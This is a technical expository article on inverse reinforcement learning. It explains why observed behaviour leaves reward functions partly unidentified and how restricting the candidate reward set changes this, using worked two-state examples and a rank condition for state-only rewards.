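# Restricting the candidate reward functions in reward learning: how prior assumptions change what behaviour can identify

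## Why does behaviour leave the reward function open?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A learner watches an agent act and looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to what happens at each step, that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Biologists have used it to study animals, and some researchers hope to infer people's preferences from their choices.

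Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover a quadratic cost function from the optimal way of controlling a system. Economists took up a similar question about utility functions in the 1970s. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, he already saw that it is ill-posed. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and watching for longer doesn't help. To arrive at a single answer, a learner therefore has to assume something beforehand about which reward functions are possible. Whether such an assumption helps depends on exactly what behaviour leaves undetermined, which is known precisely for the usual models of behaviour.

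### Environments, agents and behavioural models

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state is given the current state and action. At each step the agent receives a reward, which in the most general version depends on the whole transition (the state, the action and the next state). Simpler versions let it depend on the state and action, or on the state alone. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

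A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) with which the agent takes action a in state s. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Its close relative Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For a reward f(s,a), with s' standing for the next state,

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')].

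The agent's choices depend on Q, which in that equation is the sum of the immediate reward for an action and the value of the next state. Behaviour shows only this sum, so it can't separate the two parts.

To get from a policy back to a reward, a learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. The simplest model is optimality: the agent takes only actions with the highest Q. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but rarely expensive ones. It chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/λ), where Q\* is the Q-function of an optimal policy and the temperature λ sets how noisy the agent is. A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) agent has a different objective. It maximises the discounted sum of rewards plus, at each step, λ times the entropy of its own action probabilities (entropy measures how evenly the probabilities spread).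 The best policy for that objective also has an exponential form,

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

except that Q and V now include the future entropy bonuses, and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum running over the actions. Roughly, the Boltzmann-rational agent plans as if it will never slip again, while the MCE agent allows for its own later randomness.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call these three the standard models because most IRL algorithms assume one of them. They acknowledge that real people fit none of the three, but we will assume for now that the learner has the right model.

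Suppose also that the learner knows the policy exactly. A real learner has only a record of states and actions, but if the agent is noisy and can get from any state to any other, the share of visits to s on which the agent chose a converges to π(a|s) as the record grows. The learner can estimate the transition probabilities by counting in the same way. More observations of the same behaviour therefore cannot resolve any ambiguity about the reward function that remains once the policy and transition probabilities are known.

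### Two rewards, one behaviour

An example world has two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, "go to s1" and "go to s2". Both actions always succeed from either state, and going to the current state means staying there. The agent is an MCE agent with temperature 1 and γ = 0.9.

Reward A gives the agent 1 for every step it spends in s1, whatever action it takes there. Reward B gives it 0.9 for every move to s1, including when it stays there. The two rewards represent different preferences, one for being in s1 and the other for going there.

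Under reward A, the two states offer the same actions with the same destinations, so s1 is worth 1 more than s2. Going to s1 gives no immediate reward, but the extra value of 1 comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9. Under reward B, the two states are equally valuable, and going to s1 gives an immediate reward of 0.9. In both cases, "go to s1" has a Q-value 0.9 higher than "go to s2", and the agent goes to s1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9) = 0.711. A Boltzmann-rational agent at the same temperature would do the same in this environment. Since both rewards produce the same behaviour, no record of it, however long, can distinguish them.

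A learner that picked the wrong one of these two rewards would mispredict the agent's behaviour if γ fell to 0.5, as if the same agent became less patient. With reward A, the later gain from s1 would then count for only 0.5, and the probability of going to s1 would drop to 0.622. With reward B, the probability would stay at 0.711 because the gain is immediate.

There are more extreme cases than these two. A reward function can give x for each step in s1 and y for each move to s1. The advantage of going to s1 is then γx + y, so at γ = 0.9 every pair with 0.9x + y = 0.9 fits the observed behaviour. One example is reward C, with x = 3 and y = −1.8, which rewards each step in s1 but penalises each move there. At γ = 0.5, its advantage for s1 is −0.3, and the agent mostly goes to s2.

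| Reward | Stay in s1 | s1 to s2 | s2 to s1 | Stay in s2 | Chance of "go to s1", γ = 0.9 | Chance of "go to s1", γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| C | 1.2 | 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.426 |

Economists call this worry the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern fitted to people's decisions under one economic policy will change when the policy does. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as the reason to seek the agent's actual reward rather than just any reward that reproduces its behaviour.

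### Every reward that fits

For MCE agents, Cao and colleagues worked out the complete set of state-action rewards behind a given policy. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and fix γ, λ and the transition probabilities. Now pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s)

produces exactly the policy π, and v is its value function. No other state-action reward produces π.

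Half of the proof rearranges the formula for the MCE policy. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). Solving for f shows that every reward that produces π has the stated form, with that reward's value function in place of v.

The other half has to show that an arbitrary v really works. Build f from v, let V be the true value function of that f, and write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the mismatch. Putting f into the equation for V gives

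exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]),

with the sum again over actions. Look at the state where g is largest. The right-hand side is an average of terms, none of which can exceed exp(γ max g). So max g is at most γ max g, and since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same reasoning at the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative. Hence g is zero everywhere, and V equals v.

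In the two-state world, the formula recovers both reward A and reward B, up to an added constant. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy. The agent goes to s1 with probability 0.711 and to s2 with probability 0.289, and the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.341 and −1.241. Setting v to zero in both states gives −0.341 for going to s1 and −1.241 for going to s2, which is reward B with 1.241 subtracted everywhere. Setting v(s1) = 1 and v(s2) = 0 gives −0.241 for any action in s1 and −1.241 for any action in s2, which is reward A with 1.241 subtracted everywhere.

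A state-action reward consists of |S| × |A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. This leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the two-state world, these are the harmless constant and the trade-off between x and y, which was not harmless. A world with a thousand states leaves a thousand numbers undetermined, however many actions the agent has.

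An optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about the reward than a noisy agent's. The optimal agent goes to s1 every time under any reward with 0.9x + y above zero, so its behaviour reveals only the sign of 0.9x + y, whereas the noisy agent's behaviour reveals the value. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

### Shaping, redistribution and scaling

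In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition, where Φ is a function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The discounted potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves, so over a whole run only −Φ of the starting state remains. No policy can affect that term, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. The free terms in Cao and colleagues' formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. For state-action rewards, all changes of the form γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) make up what we can call the shaping subspace.

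Shaping reward B with Φ(s1) = −1 and Φ(s2) = 0 produces reward A. The reward for staying in s1 rises by 0.1 to 1, the reward for leaving s1 rises by 1 to 1, and the reward for entering s1 from s2 falls by 0.9 to 0. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping, with the same potential in every state. But the shaping terms cancel only for the γ in the formula, which is why changing the discount factor distinguished the two rewards.

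*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) adds another ambiguity, called S'-redistribution, which arises when the reward can depend on the next state. S'-redistribution is any change to the rewards of the possible next states that keeps their expected value the same for each state and action. Transitions that never happen can have any reward. For example, if an action leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability, replacing a reward of 1 for each state with 2 for s1 and 0 for s2 makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected total reward.

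That last clause matters when the transition probabilities change. In the two-state world, choosing "go to s1" never leads to s2, so reward B could attach −100 to that event without affecting behaviour. If the action starts to fail one time in ten, the expected immediate reward for choosing it falls from 0.9 to −9.19, and the agent stays away from s1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be chosen to have any expected value in the new world. Allowing rewards to depend only on the state and the action eliminates S'-redistribution but leaves most shaping in place, and all of it in a deterministic world such as the original two-state one.

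Finally, scaling multiplies the reward by a positive constant. This never changes which policy is optimal, but it does change how a noisy agent behaves. Doubling the reward doubles how much the agent loses by a mistake, so it makes fewer mistakes. With reward A, doubling raises the probability that the agent goes to s1 from 0.711 to 0.858. The learner can infer the scale from this behaviour only if it knows the temperature, because doubling both the reward and the temperature returns the probability to 0.711.

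For transition rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The same holds for MCE policies. A set of rewards that all produce the same policy is an ambiguity class. These classes are much larger for optimal agents, even ones that reveal every action tied for best. For those agents, a second reward fits whenever the same actions come out best under some new value function, by any margin. Somewhat surprisingly, a noisy agent is therefore more informative than a flawless one, because the rate at which it chooses a worse action reveals how much worse that action is than the best one.

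### How much does a learner need to know?

So far, "open" has meant that behaviour cannot determine the exact reward function. It never can, because the same policy fits the reward function with any constant added. Often the exact function is not needed, and researchers use "identified" for several weaker results.

At most, behaviour could identify the reward function up to an additive constant. This would be enough to predict the agent's behaviour under any discount factor and transition probabilities, because rewards that differ only by a constant lead to the same behaviour in every such case.

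A weaker goal is to identify how the reward orders policies, from worst to best, in the environment where the learner watched the agent. Skalse and Abate showed that two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy leaves only these differences open, so it always identifies the ordering. Rewards A, B and C order all policies the same way at γ = 0.9, so any of them would work equally well for training a robot to do the demonstrated job in the same environment with the same discounting. This guarantee no longer holds if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

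An optimal policy doesn't even identify the ordering, except in a world with one state and two actions. With three actions, a learner that sees the agent always take the best one cannot tell which of the other two is second best. The learner can still compute an optimal policy for the same environment, which is enough for some purposes.

This suggests a more practical standard, which Skalse and colleagues made precise. Whether the ambiguity is tolerable depends on what the learnt reward will be used to produce, such as a policy, a forecast or a ranking of options. It is tolerable if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result for that use. By this test, the ambiguity between A and B doesn't matter for copying the agent at γ = 0.9, but it prevents us from predicting the agent's behaviour at γ = 0.5. People who call IRL hopelessly ambiguous and people who find it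 works well enough may have different uses in mind.

When the ambiguity is not tolerable, one remedy is more varied data. Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ enough for a certain system of linear equations to have no spurious solutions. The two-state world meets this condition. Suppose the learner observes 0.711 at γ = 0.9 and 0.622 at γ = 0.5. Then 0.9x + y = 0.9 and 0.5x + y = 0.5, which gives x = 1 and y = 0, so the agent has reward A. But this method requires a second setting in which the agent certainly has the same reward, and a learner can rarely arrange one, since it can't change a person's discount factor at will.

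### Restricting the candidates

The other remedy is to rule out some rewards before looking at the data. The learner considers only a candidate set, R-hat, which is smaller than the set R of all reward functions. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, this restriction assumes that the true reward lies in R-hat and requires the learner to return only members of R-hat. The learner's designer can guarantee that the requirement is met, but the assumption is about the agent and may be false.

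The learner is then left with only the rewards in the ambiguity class that also lie in R-hat. The restriction identifies the reward exactly if one remains, or up to a constant if those remaining differ only by a constant. The two-state world shows that the result depends on which restriction is chosen. If only rewards that depend on the state are allowed, reward A is the only one left, up to a constant. If only rewards that depend on the action are allowed, reward B is the only one left. Both fit the data perfectly, but they give different forecasts at γ = 0.5. A unique answer therefore shows that the assumption was strong enough to single out a reward, but is no evidence that the assumption was true. The observed policy can't provide that evidence, because both rewards predict it exactly.

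Learners restrict the candidate reward functions in several ways. Many let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out rewards for particular actions. Others describe each state or action by a short list of known features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list this linearity among the structural assumptions that IRL can build into its rewards, along with sparsity, the assumption that most of the numbers that define the reward are zero. A preference for simple rewards is similar to sparsity but less strict. Bayesian learners can keep every reward function as a candidate, giving each a prior probability and updating it with the data. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, which is closely related to IRL, often fix the payoff of one option in advance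 and measure all the others against it.

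## What changes, in general, when the candidate set shrinks?

A reward learner can include prior assumptions about how to choose among rewards that fit the behaviour, and about which rewards the agent might really have. People easily confuse the two, because anyone who builds a learner that prefers simple rewards probably also believes that the true reward is simple. Skalse and Abate separate them in the appendices to their paper and find that neither helps much alone, but that together they can help a great deal, depending on the candidate set.

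### Choosing among the rewards that fit

When several rewards fit the observed behaviour, a learner still has to return one. It might return the one with the smallest values, the one that depends only on the state, or the first one its search finds. Skalse and Abate call any such rule an inductive bias. Formally, it is a function I that takes the observed behaviour and returns one reward that would produce it.

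Even a good rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour can pick the wrong one, because the true reward might be an awkward one like C, which the rule would never pick. Let f(R) be the behaviour that a reward R produces, let I(f(R)) be the reward that the rule picks for that behaviour, and let g(R) be whatever we want to compute from the reward, such as a forecast at another discount factor. The rule succeeds if g(I(f(R))) = g(R) for every true reward R. Skalse and Abate proved that a rule can succeed only if rewards with the same behaviour always have the same g, in which case every other rule succeeds too.

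To prove this, suppose that R1 and R2 produce the same behaviour. The learner then receives the same input from both, so it returns the same reward, H. If the learner succeeds when the true reward is R1, then g(H) = g(R1). If it also succeeds when the true reward is R2, then g(H) = g(R2), so g(R1) = g(R2). Conversely, if rewards that produce the same behaviour always agree on g, then any H that fits the data gives the correct value of g, however the learner picked it.

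Rewards A and B give different forecasts at γ = 0.5. A learner that returns a state-only reward whenever one fits will return A, so its forecast will be right for an agent with reward A and wrong for an agent with reward B. The reverse is true of a learner that returns B, and no rule for choosing between the two rewards gives the right forecast for both agents.

This result counts an answer as either right or wrong. If a nearly correct answer is better than a distant one, a choice rule can help a little. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards by removing from each everything that shaping and S'-redistribution can change, rescaling what is left to length one, and taking half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards order all policies the same way, and 1 if they order them in exactly opposite ways. The diameter of an ambiguity class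 is the largest distance between two of its members. If a class contains two rewards at distance δ, then by the triangle inequality any answer is at least δ/2 away from one of them. Picking from the middle of the class can therefore at most halve the learner's worst error.

A reward that lies between two candidates may not help anyone choose a policy. At γ = 0.5, going to s1 has an advantage of 0.5 under reward A and −0.3 under reward C, so the two rewards order policies in opposite ways and are at distance 1. The reward that gives 2.25 for each step in s1 and −1.125 for each move there lies between them. It fits the behaviour at γ = 0.9, because 0.9 × 2.25 − 1.125 = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 its advantage for s1 is exactly zero, and it is at distance 0.5 from both A and C. A learner that returns this reward halves its worst error, but all policies are equally good under that reward at γ = 0.5.

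A choice rule is always right only for agents whose true reward is one the rule would return. Preferring certain rewards is therefore only as justified as the belief that the true reward is among them. The next question is whether that belief would be enough to identify the reward without the preference.

### Assuming something about the true reward only

Suppose an engineer is confident that people care only about the state they are in, but trains a large neural network that can represent any reward function. The engineer's assumption about the true reward then does not restrict the learner.

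Skalse and Abate found that restricting the candidate rewards mostly doesn't make the negative results about IRL less important in practice. Impossibility proofs often depend on a single strange example, and such a proof hardly matters in practice if no real agent has the strange reward. But their main negative results hold whatever the true reward is. These results are about learning a reward in one environment and using it under different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. In the new setting, every ambiguity class has diameter 1, the largest possible, so some reward that fits the behaviour equally well is at least about half the maximum distance from the true one.

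Reward C is a misleading counterpart of reward A, and the same construction produces one for any reward. It adds t to the reward for each step taken in s1 and subtracts 0.9t from the reward for each move into s1. This leaves behaviour at γ = 0.9 unchanged but lowers the advantage of s1 at γ = 0.5 by 0.4t, so a suitable t can produce any advantage. Even knowing for certain that the agent has reward A would not help if the learner could still return C. Skalse and Abate name only one exception, a result about small errors in the observed policy, whose proof uses true rewards very close to zero.

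### Restricting the truth and the answer together

C can cause harm only because the learner is free to return it. If the true reward function and the learner's output must both lie in R-hat, a harmful reward function that fits the behaviour as well as the true one matters only if it is also in R-hat.

If rewards that produce the same behaviour always agree for some use, then they also agree when the candidates are restricted to any subset R-hat. For example, an MCE policy identifies how the reward orders policies in the environment where the learner watched the agent. This stays true if the candidates are the sparse rewards, the state-only rewards or any other collection. Removing rewards from an ambiguity class also can't increase the distances between those that remain, so the worst case, measured by the largest diameter of any class, can't get worse. Skalse and Abate call this largest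 diameter the upper diameter.

Restricting the candidate set can raise the lower diameter, the smallest diameter of any class, so they are mistaken in making the same claim about it. One example is a world with one state and three actions, where the agent reveals every action tied for best. Rewards that make all three actions equally good form one class. These rewards all rank policies as equal, so the class has diameter 0, and the lower diameter over all rewards is therefore 0. If the candidate set contains only two rewards, which give the three actions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), both make the first action best and so fall into one class. The distance between them is 0.5, so the lower diameter rises to 0.5. A more natural restriction, which excludes every reward with a tie for best, raises it to 0.87.

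No class has grown in this example. The restriction removed the easiest cases, and the easiest remaining case is harder. Assigning diameter 0 to empty classes would rescue the claim, but then any restriction that emptied even one class would have a lower diameter of 0, making the measure uninformative. Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, which includes Skalse and Abate's analysis, explicitly excludes empty classes from the definition but keeps the claim. The paper's proof also prints its key inequality the wrong way round. The correct version is that the part of a class that lies in R-hat has a diameter no greater than that of the whole class. With this corrected, the argument works for the upper diameter. Skalse and Abate's favourable result about restricted sets depends on the worst case, so the mistake about the lower diameter does little damage.

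Negative results, unlike positive ones, may not carry over to a smaller candidate set. A negative result needs only one pair of rewards that produce the same behaviour but differ in some way that matters, and R-hat may not contain such a pair. In the extreme case, the designer allows only one reward, A, and there is no ambiguity under any behavioural model in any environment. The learner also has nothing to learn, since the designer supplied all the information and the learner could have returned A before seeing the agent.

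In a less trivial example, where the learner does learn something from the agent, the candidates are all multiples of reward A, whether positive, negative or zero. Within this set, an optimal agent's behaviour identifies how its reward orders policies, which it doesn't do in general. If the agent always goes to s1, the multiple is positive. If it always goes to s2, the multiple is negative, and if both actions are optimal everywhere, the multiple is zero. All positive multiples order policies the same way, and all negative multiples give the reverse order, so only the scale remains unknown.

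How much behaviour can identify therefore depends on how the candidates differ from each other, and the number of candidates is a poor guide to it. A noisy agent's behaviour at γ = 0.9 will never separate A from B, even when they are the only two candidates. There are infinitely many multiples of A, yet the behaviour of an MCE agent with a known temperature identifies every one of them exactly.

### A test on differences

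Two state-action rewards produce the same MCE policy exactly when their difference lies in the shaping subspace. This follows from Cao and colleagues' formula, in which the state-action rewards behind a given policy differ only in the choice of a function of the state. If two such rewards have functions v and u, subtracting the second from the first cancels the policy term and leaves −γE[w(s')] + w(s), where w = v − u. This is the element of the shaping subspace with potential Φ = −w. Conversely, adding an element of the shaping subspace to a reward changes only its v, so the policy stays the same.

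MCE behaviour identifies every member of a candidate set exactly when no two members differ by a nonzero element of the shaping subspace. If identification up to a constant is enough, members may also differ by a constant. The same test applies to Boltzmann-rational agents, because the same differences leave their policies unchanged. Geometrically, the ambiguity classes are parallel copies of the shaping subspace, and a candidate set allows full identification when it contains at most one reward function from each copy.

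Many candidate sets are linear, which means that sums and multiples of candidates are also candidates. The difference between two members is then itself a member, so the set passes the test exactly when the only reward it shares with the shaping subspace is the zero reward. The shaping subspace has |S| dimensions, one for each state, because different potentials always give different shaping terms. If two potentials gave the same term, their difference Φ would satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')] for every state and action. The largest absolute value of Φ would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere. State-action rewards have |S| × |A| dimensions, and two linear sets that share only the zero reward can't have more dimensions between them than the space that contains them. A linear candidate set that passes the test therefore has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

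For behaviour to identify the reward, a linear candidate set can have at most as many dimensions as a policy has independent action probabilities, because a learner can't recover more numbers than it observes. With ten states and three actions, the limit is 20 of the 30 dimensions. With only one action, it is zero, because an agent without choices reveals nothing about its reward. If the reward only has to be identified up to an additive constant, the limit rises by one.

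Rewards that depend on the whole transition have |S| × |A| × |S| dimensions, but the same limit applies. Skalse and Abate show that S'-redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S| − 1) of them and shaping for another |S|, with no overlap, which again leaves |S|(|A| − 1) as the most behaviour can determine. In the two-state world, behaviour leaves open six of the eight dimensions of transition rewards and two of the four dimensions of state-action rewards, so it determines two dimensions in both cases.

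A small enough dimension is necessary but not sufficient. The limit in the two-state world is two, and several sets at or below it fail:

| Linear candidate set | Dimensions | Shaping rewards in the set | What MCE behaviour leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state-action rewards | 4 | All of them | Two numbers |
| x for each step in s1, y for each move to s1 | 2 | Those with y = −0.9x | One number |
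| Rewards that depend only on the state | 2 | Constants | An added constant |
| Multiples of A | 1 | Only zero | Nothing |
| Multiples of A − B | 1 | All of them | Everything |

The last set is the worst possible choice, because behaviour can't be used to distinguish any of its reward functions. A − B gives 1 for each step taken in s1 and −0.9 for each move into s1, and these cancel exactly at γ = 0.9. The agent therefore chooses each action half the time under every multiple of A − B.

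A linear set picked at random, with few enough dimensions, would almost certainly pass the test. But designers don't pick sets at random, and a set with a natural description can easily include a shaping reward, as the constants in the state-only set show. A set can also barely pass. Suppose the designer assumes y = −0.89x. This set shares only the zero reward with the shaping subspace, so exact knowledge of the policy would determine x. But the advantage of s1 is only 0.01x, so the learner needs x = 90 to explain an advantage of 0.9. An error of 0.01 in the estimated advantage would shift x by 1, whereas with y = 0 it would shift x by about 0.011. Reducing the standard error of the advantage to 0.01 takes about 49,000 observed choices, so a set like this is a serious problem for a learner with real data, even though it passes the test.

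Limiting the size of the rewards also fails the test. A designer might require every state-action reward to lie between 0 and 1. The resulting set is not linear, but most of its members can be changed slightly in any direction, including by shaping, without leaving the set. Rewards A and B both satisfy the requirement, so the learner still can't choose between them.

Such limits can still make a forecast fairly precise, even when they leave infinitely many rewards possible. Shaping reward A with a potential Φ produces the other rewards that fit the behaviour, and it raises the advantage of s1 at γ = 0.5 by 0.4(Φ(s1) − Φ(s2)). Keeping all four rewards between 0 and 1 restricts Φ(s1) − Φ(s2) to between 0 and about 1.05, so the forecast for γ = 0.5 must be between 0.622 and 0.715. Without the limits, it could be any probability.

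### Optimal behaviour and infinite candidate sets

An optimal agent's behaviour cannot fully identify the reward within any infinite candidate set. Behaviour shows at most which actions are optimal in each state. These form a non-empty subset of the actions, so there are 2^|A| − 1 possibilities for each state and (2^|A| − 1)^|S| possible patterns over all the states. Because this number is finite, some rewards in an infinite set must share a pattern. The two-state world has 3 × 3 = 9 patterns, and a world with ten states and three actions has 7^10, or about 282 million.

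The number of possible patterns can be large, but it is always finite, so an infinite candidate set must contain at least two rewards that share a pattern. No observation of optimal behaviour in that environment can separate them. In the two-state world, even a set of ten rewards is too large for each to have its own pattern. Watching the agent in a second environment with the same states and actions would square the number of possible patterns but leave it finite.

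The probabilities in an MCE policy vary continuously, so a one-dimensional set like the multiples of A can have a different MCE policy for every member. Optimal behaviour only divides that set into three groups, as described above. It still identifies the ordering of policies, because the rewards in the set produce only three orderings. The counting argument therefore rules out recovering the exact reward from optimal behaviour when the candidate set is infinite, but weaker kinds of identification may still be possible if the set is well chosen.

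Skalse and colleagues point out a loophole in this argument. An agent with two equally good actions may choose between them with any probability. In principle, it could encode its entire reward function in the infinite decimal expansion of that probability, and a learner that knew the code could decode it. Skalse and colleagues exclude such schemes by assuming that an optimal policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions in each state. This assumption seems reasonable, since nobody expects the way a person breaks ties to contain a complete description of their preferences.

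### Two changes that survive only in combination

For noisy agents, the ambiguity among transition rewards consists of potential shaping and S'-redistribution. It is wrong to work out the effect of a restriction by taking each of these separately, keeping only the changes that stay inside the candidate set, and combining the results.

If the candidates are restricted to state-action rewards, which don't depend on the next state, S'-redistribution alone can't turn one candidate into another. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which depends on the next state unless Φ is constant, so the only shaping that stays within the set adds a constant. Taken separately, the two transformations leave only a constant undetermined, so behaviour seems to identify state-action rewards almost perfectly.

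Rewards A and B show that this is wrong, since both are state-action rewards and they differ by more than a constant. The reasoning fails because two changes that each lead out of the candidate set can, combined, lead back into it. Shaping with an arbitrary potential Φ produces a reward that depends on the next state. S'-redistribution then replaces γΦ(s') with its expected value for each state and action, which gives a state-action reward again. The total change is γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), with no restriction on Φ. These changes make up the entire shaping subspace, with all |S| dimensions.

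The trap is easiest to miss when actions have uncertain results. Suppose that each action in the two-state world fails one time in ten and takes the agent to the other state. Take a version of reward B that gives 0.9 for choosing "go to s1", whether or not the move succeeds, and shape it with Φ(s1) = −1 and Φ(s2) = 0. For an agent in s1 that chooses "go to s1", the reward is now 1 if it arrives in s1 and 1.9 if it ends up in s2. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.09. S'-redistribution can put 1.09 in place of both numbers. Doing this for every state and action gives a new state-action reward:

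| | Choose "go to s1" | Choose "go to s2" |
|---|---|---|
| In s1 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| In s2 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The immediate gain from choosing "go to s1" is now only 0.18 in either state. But being in s1 is worth 1 more than being in s2, and the choice raises the probability of reaching s1 from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. The total advantage is still 0.9, so the agent still chooses "go to s1" with probability 0.711. No record of behaviour in this world can distinguish the two rewards, even though no shaping or S'-redistribution within the set of state-action rewards turns one into the other.

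Skalse and colleagues discuss the two transformations separately when they consider simpler kinds of reward. They say that restricting the candidates to state-action rewards limits shaping in most environments, though not in deterministic ones. Randomness in the environment removes none of the ambiguity, though their account could easily suggest that it removes some. In a later paper, Skalse and Abate describe the problem explicitly, using state-action rewards as their example, and doubt that there is a general shortcut for finding the changes that stay inside an arbitrary candidate set.

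The test on differences avoids this problem because it compares two rewards directly and ignores the steps between them. For a linear set of state-action rewards and a noisy agent, the test is a routine calculation. It uses a matrix with one column of |S| × |A| numbers for each basis reward of the candidate set, plus |S| columns that span the shaping subspace. Behaviour identifies every reward in the set exactly when all the columns are linearly independent.

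## When is a reward that depends only on the state identified?

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state goes back to the beginnings of IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) made this assumption, also assumed that the agent behaves optimally, and still found that many rewards were consistent with the same behaviour. An agent receives the reward of its current state whichever action it takes, so its choice depends only on where each action may lead. An action is optimal when no other action leads to a next state with a higher expected value.

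This condition amounts to one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's theorem as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^−1 r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here r lists the reward of each state, P_a contains the transition probabilities for action a, and P_π contains those for the observed policy. The product (I − γP_π)^−1 r is the policy's value function, so the left-hand side is the expected next value under the policy minus the expected next value under a.

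In the two-state world, an agent that always goes to s1 satisfies these inequalities under any reward with r(s1) ≥ r(s2). With more states, behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined. If there are three states and the agent can move between any two, an optimal agent goes to the best state and stays there. Its behaviour doesn't show whether the second-best state is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. Ng and Russell used a linear program to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives.

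### The rank condition for noisy agents

For MCE agents, we can apply the test on differences. Two rewards that produce the same policy differ by γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. If both rewards depend only on the state, this difference can't depend on the action, so E[Φ(s')] must be the same for every action in a given state. A constant Φ always meets this requirement, and only adds a constant to the reward. If a non-constant Φ also meets it, the policy doesn't identify the reward even up to a constant, because this Φ changes some states' rewards by more than others'. The change is at most −(1 − γ) max Φ where Φ is largest and at least −(1 − γ) min Φ where Φ is smallest, so it can't be the same everywhere.

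We can check for such a Φ by choosing one action as a reference and building a matrix with |S|(|A| − 1) rows and |S| columns. Each row corresponds to a state and one of the other actions, and contains the next-state probabilities under that action minus those under the reference action. Multiplying the matrix by Φ gives zero exactly when, in every state, E[Φ(s')] is the same for all actions. Each row sums to zero, so the matrix sends every constant Φ to zero, and its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most |S| − 1. Behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is |S| − 1.

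Cao and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, but their statement wrongly includes γ = 0. At γ = 0 the agent ignores future rewards, so it chooses every action with equal probability under any state-only reward, and its behaviour reveals nothing about which reward it has.

When the rank is high enough, the learner can calculate the reward in three steps:

1. Multiply the log-odds between two actions by λ and divide by γ. This gives the difference between their expected next values.
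2. Solve these equations for the value V(s) of every state, up to a constant.
3. Remove the future from each value, using r(s) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γE[V(s')]. Any action a gives the same answer.

In the two-state world, both rows of the matrix are (1, −1), so its rank is 1, as required. The log-odds of going to s1 are log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9, and dividing by γ gives V(s1) − V(s2) = 1. Both states offer the same choices afterwards, so r(s1) − r(s2) is also 1, which gives reward A up to a constant.

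The agent's choices in s1 don't reveal the reward for being there, because it has already collected that reward. Its choices one step earlier do, because it can still avoid s1. The rank condition therefore fails when the agent has too little influence over where it goes next. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the matrix contains only zeros. The reward in one state is 10 higher than in all the others, but the agent still chooses every action with equal probability, just as it would if all states had the same reward.

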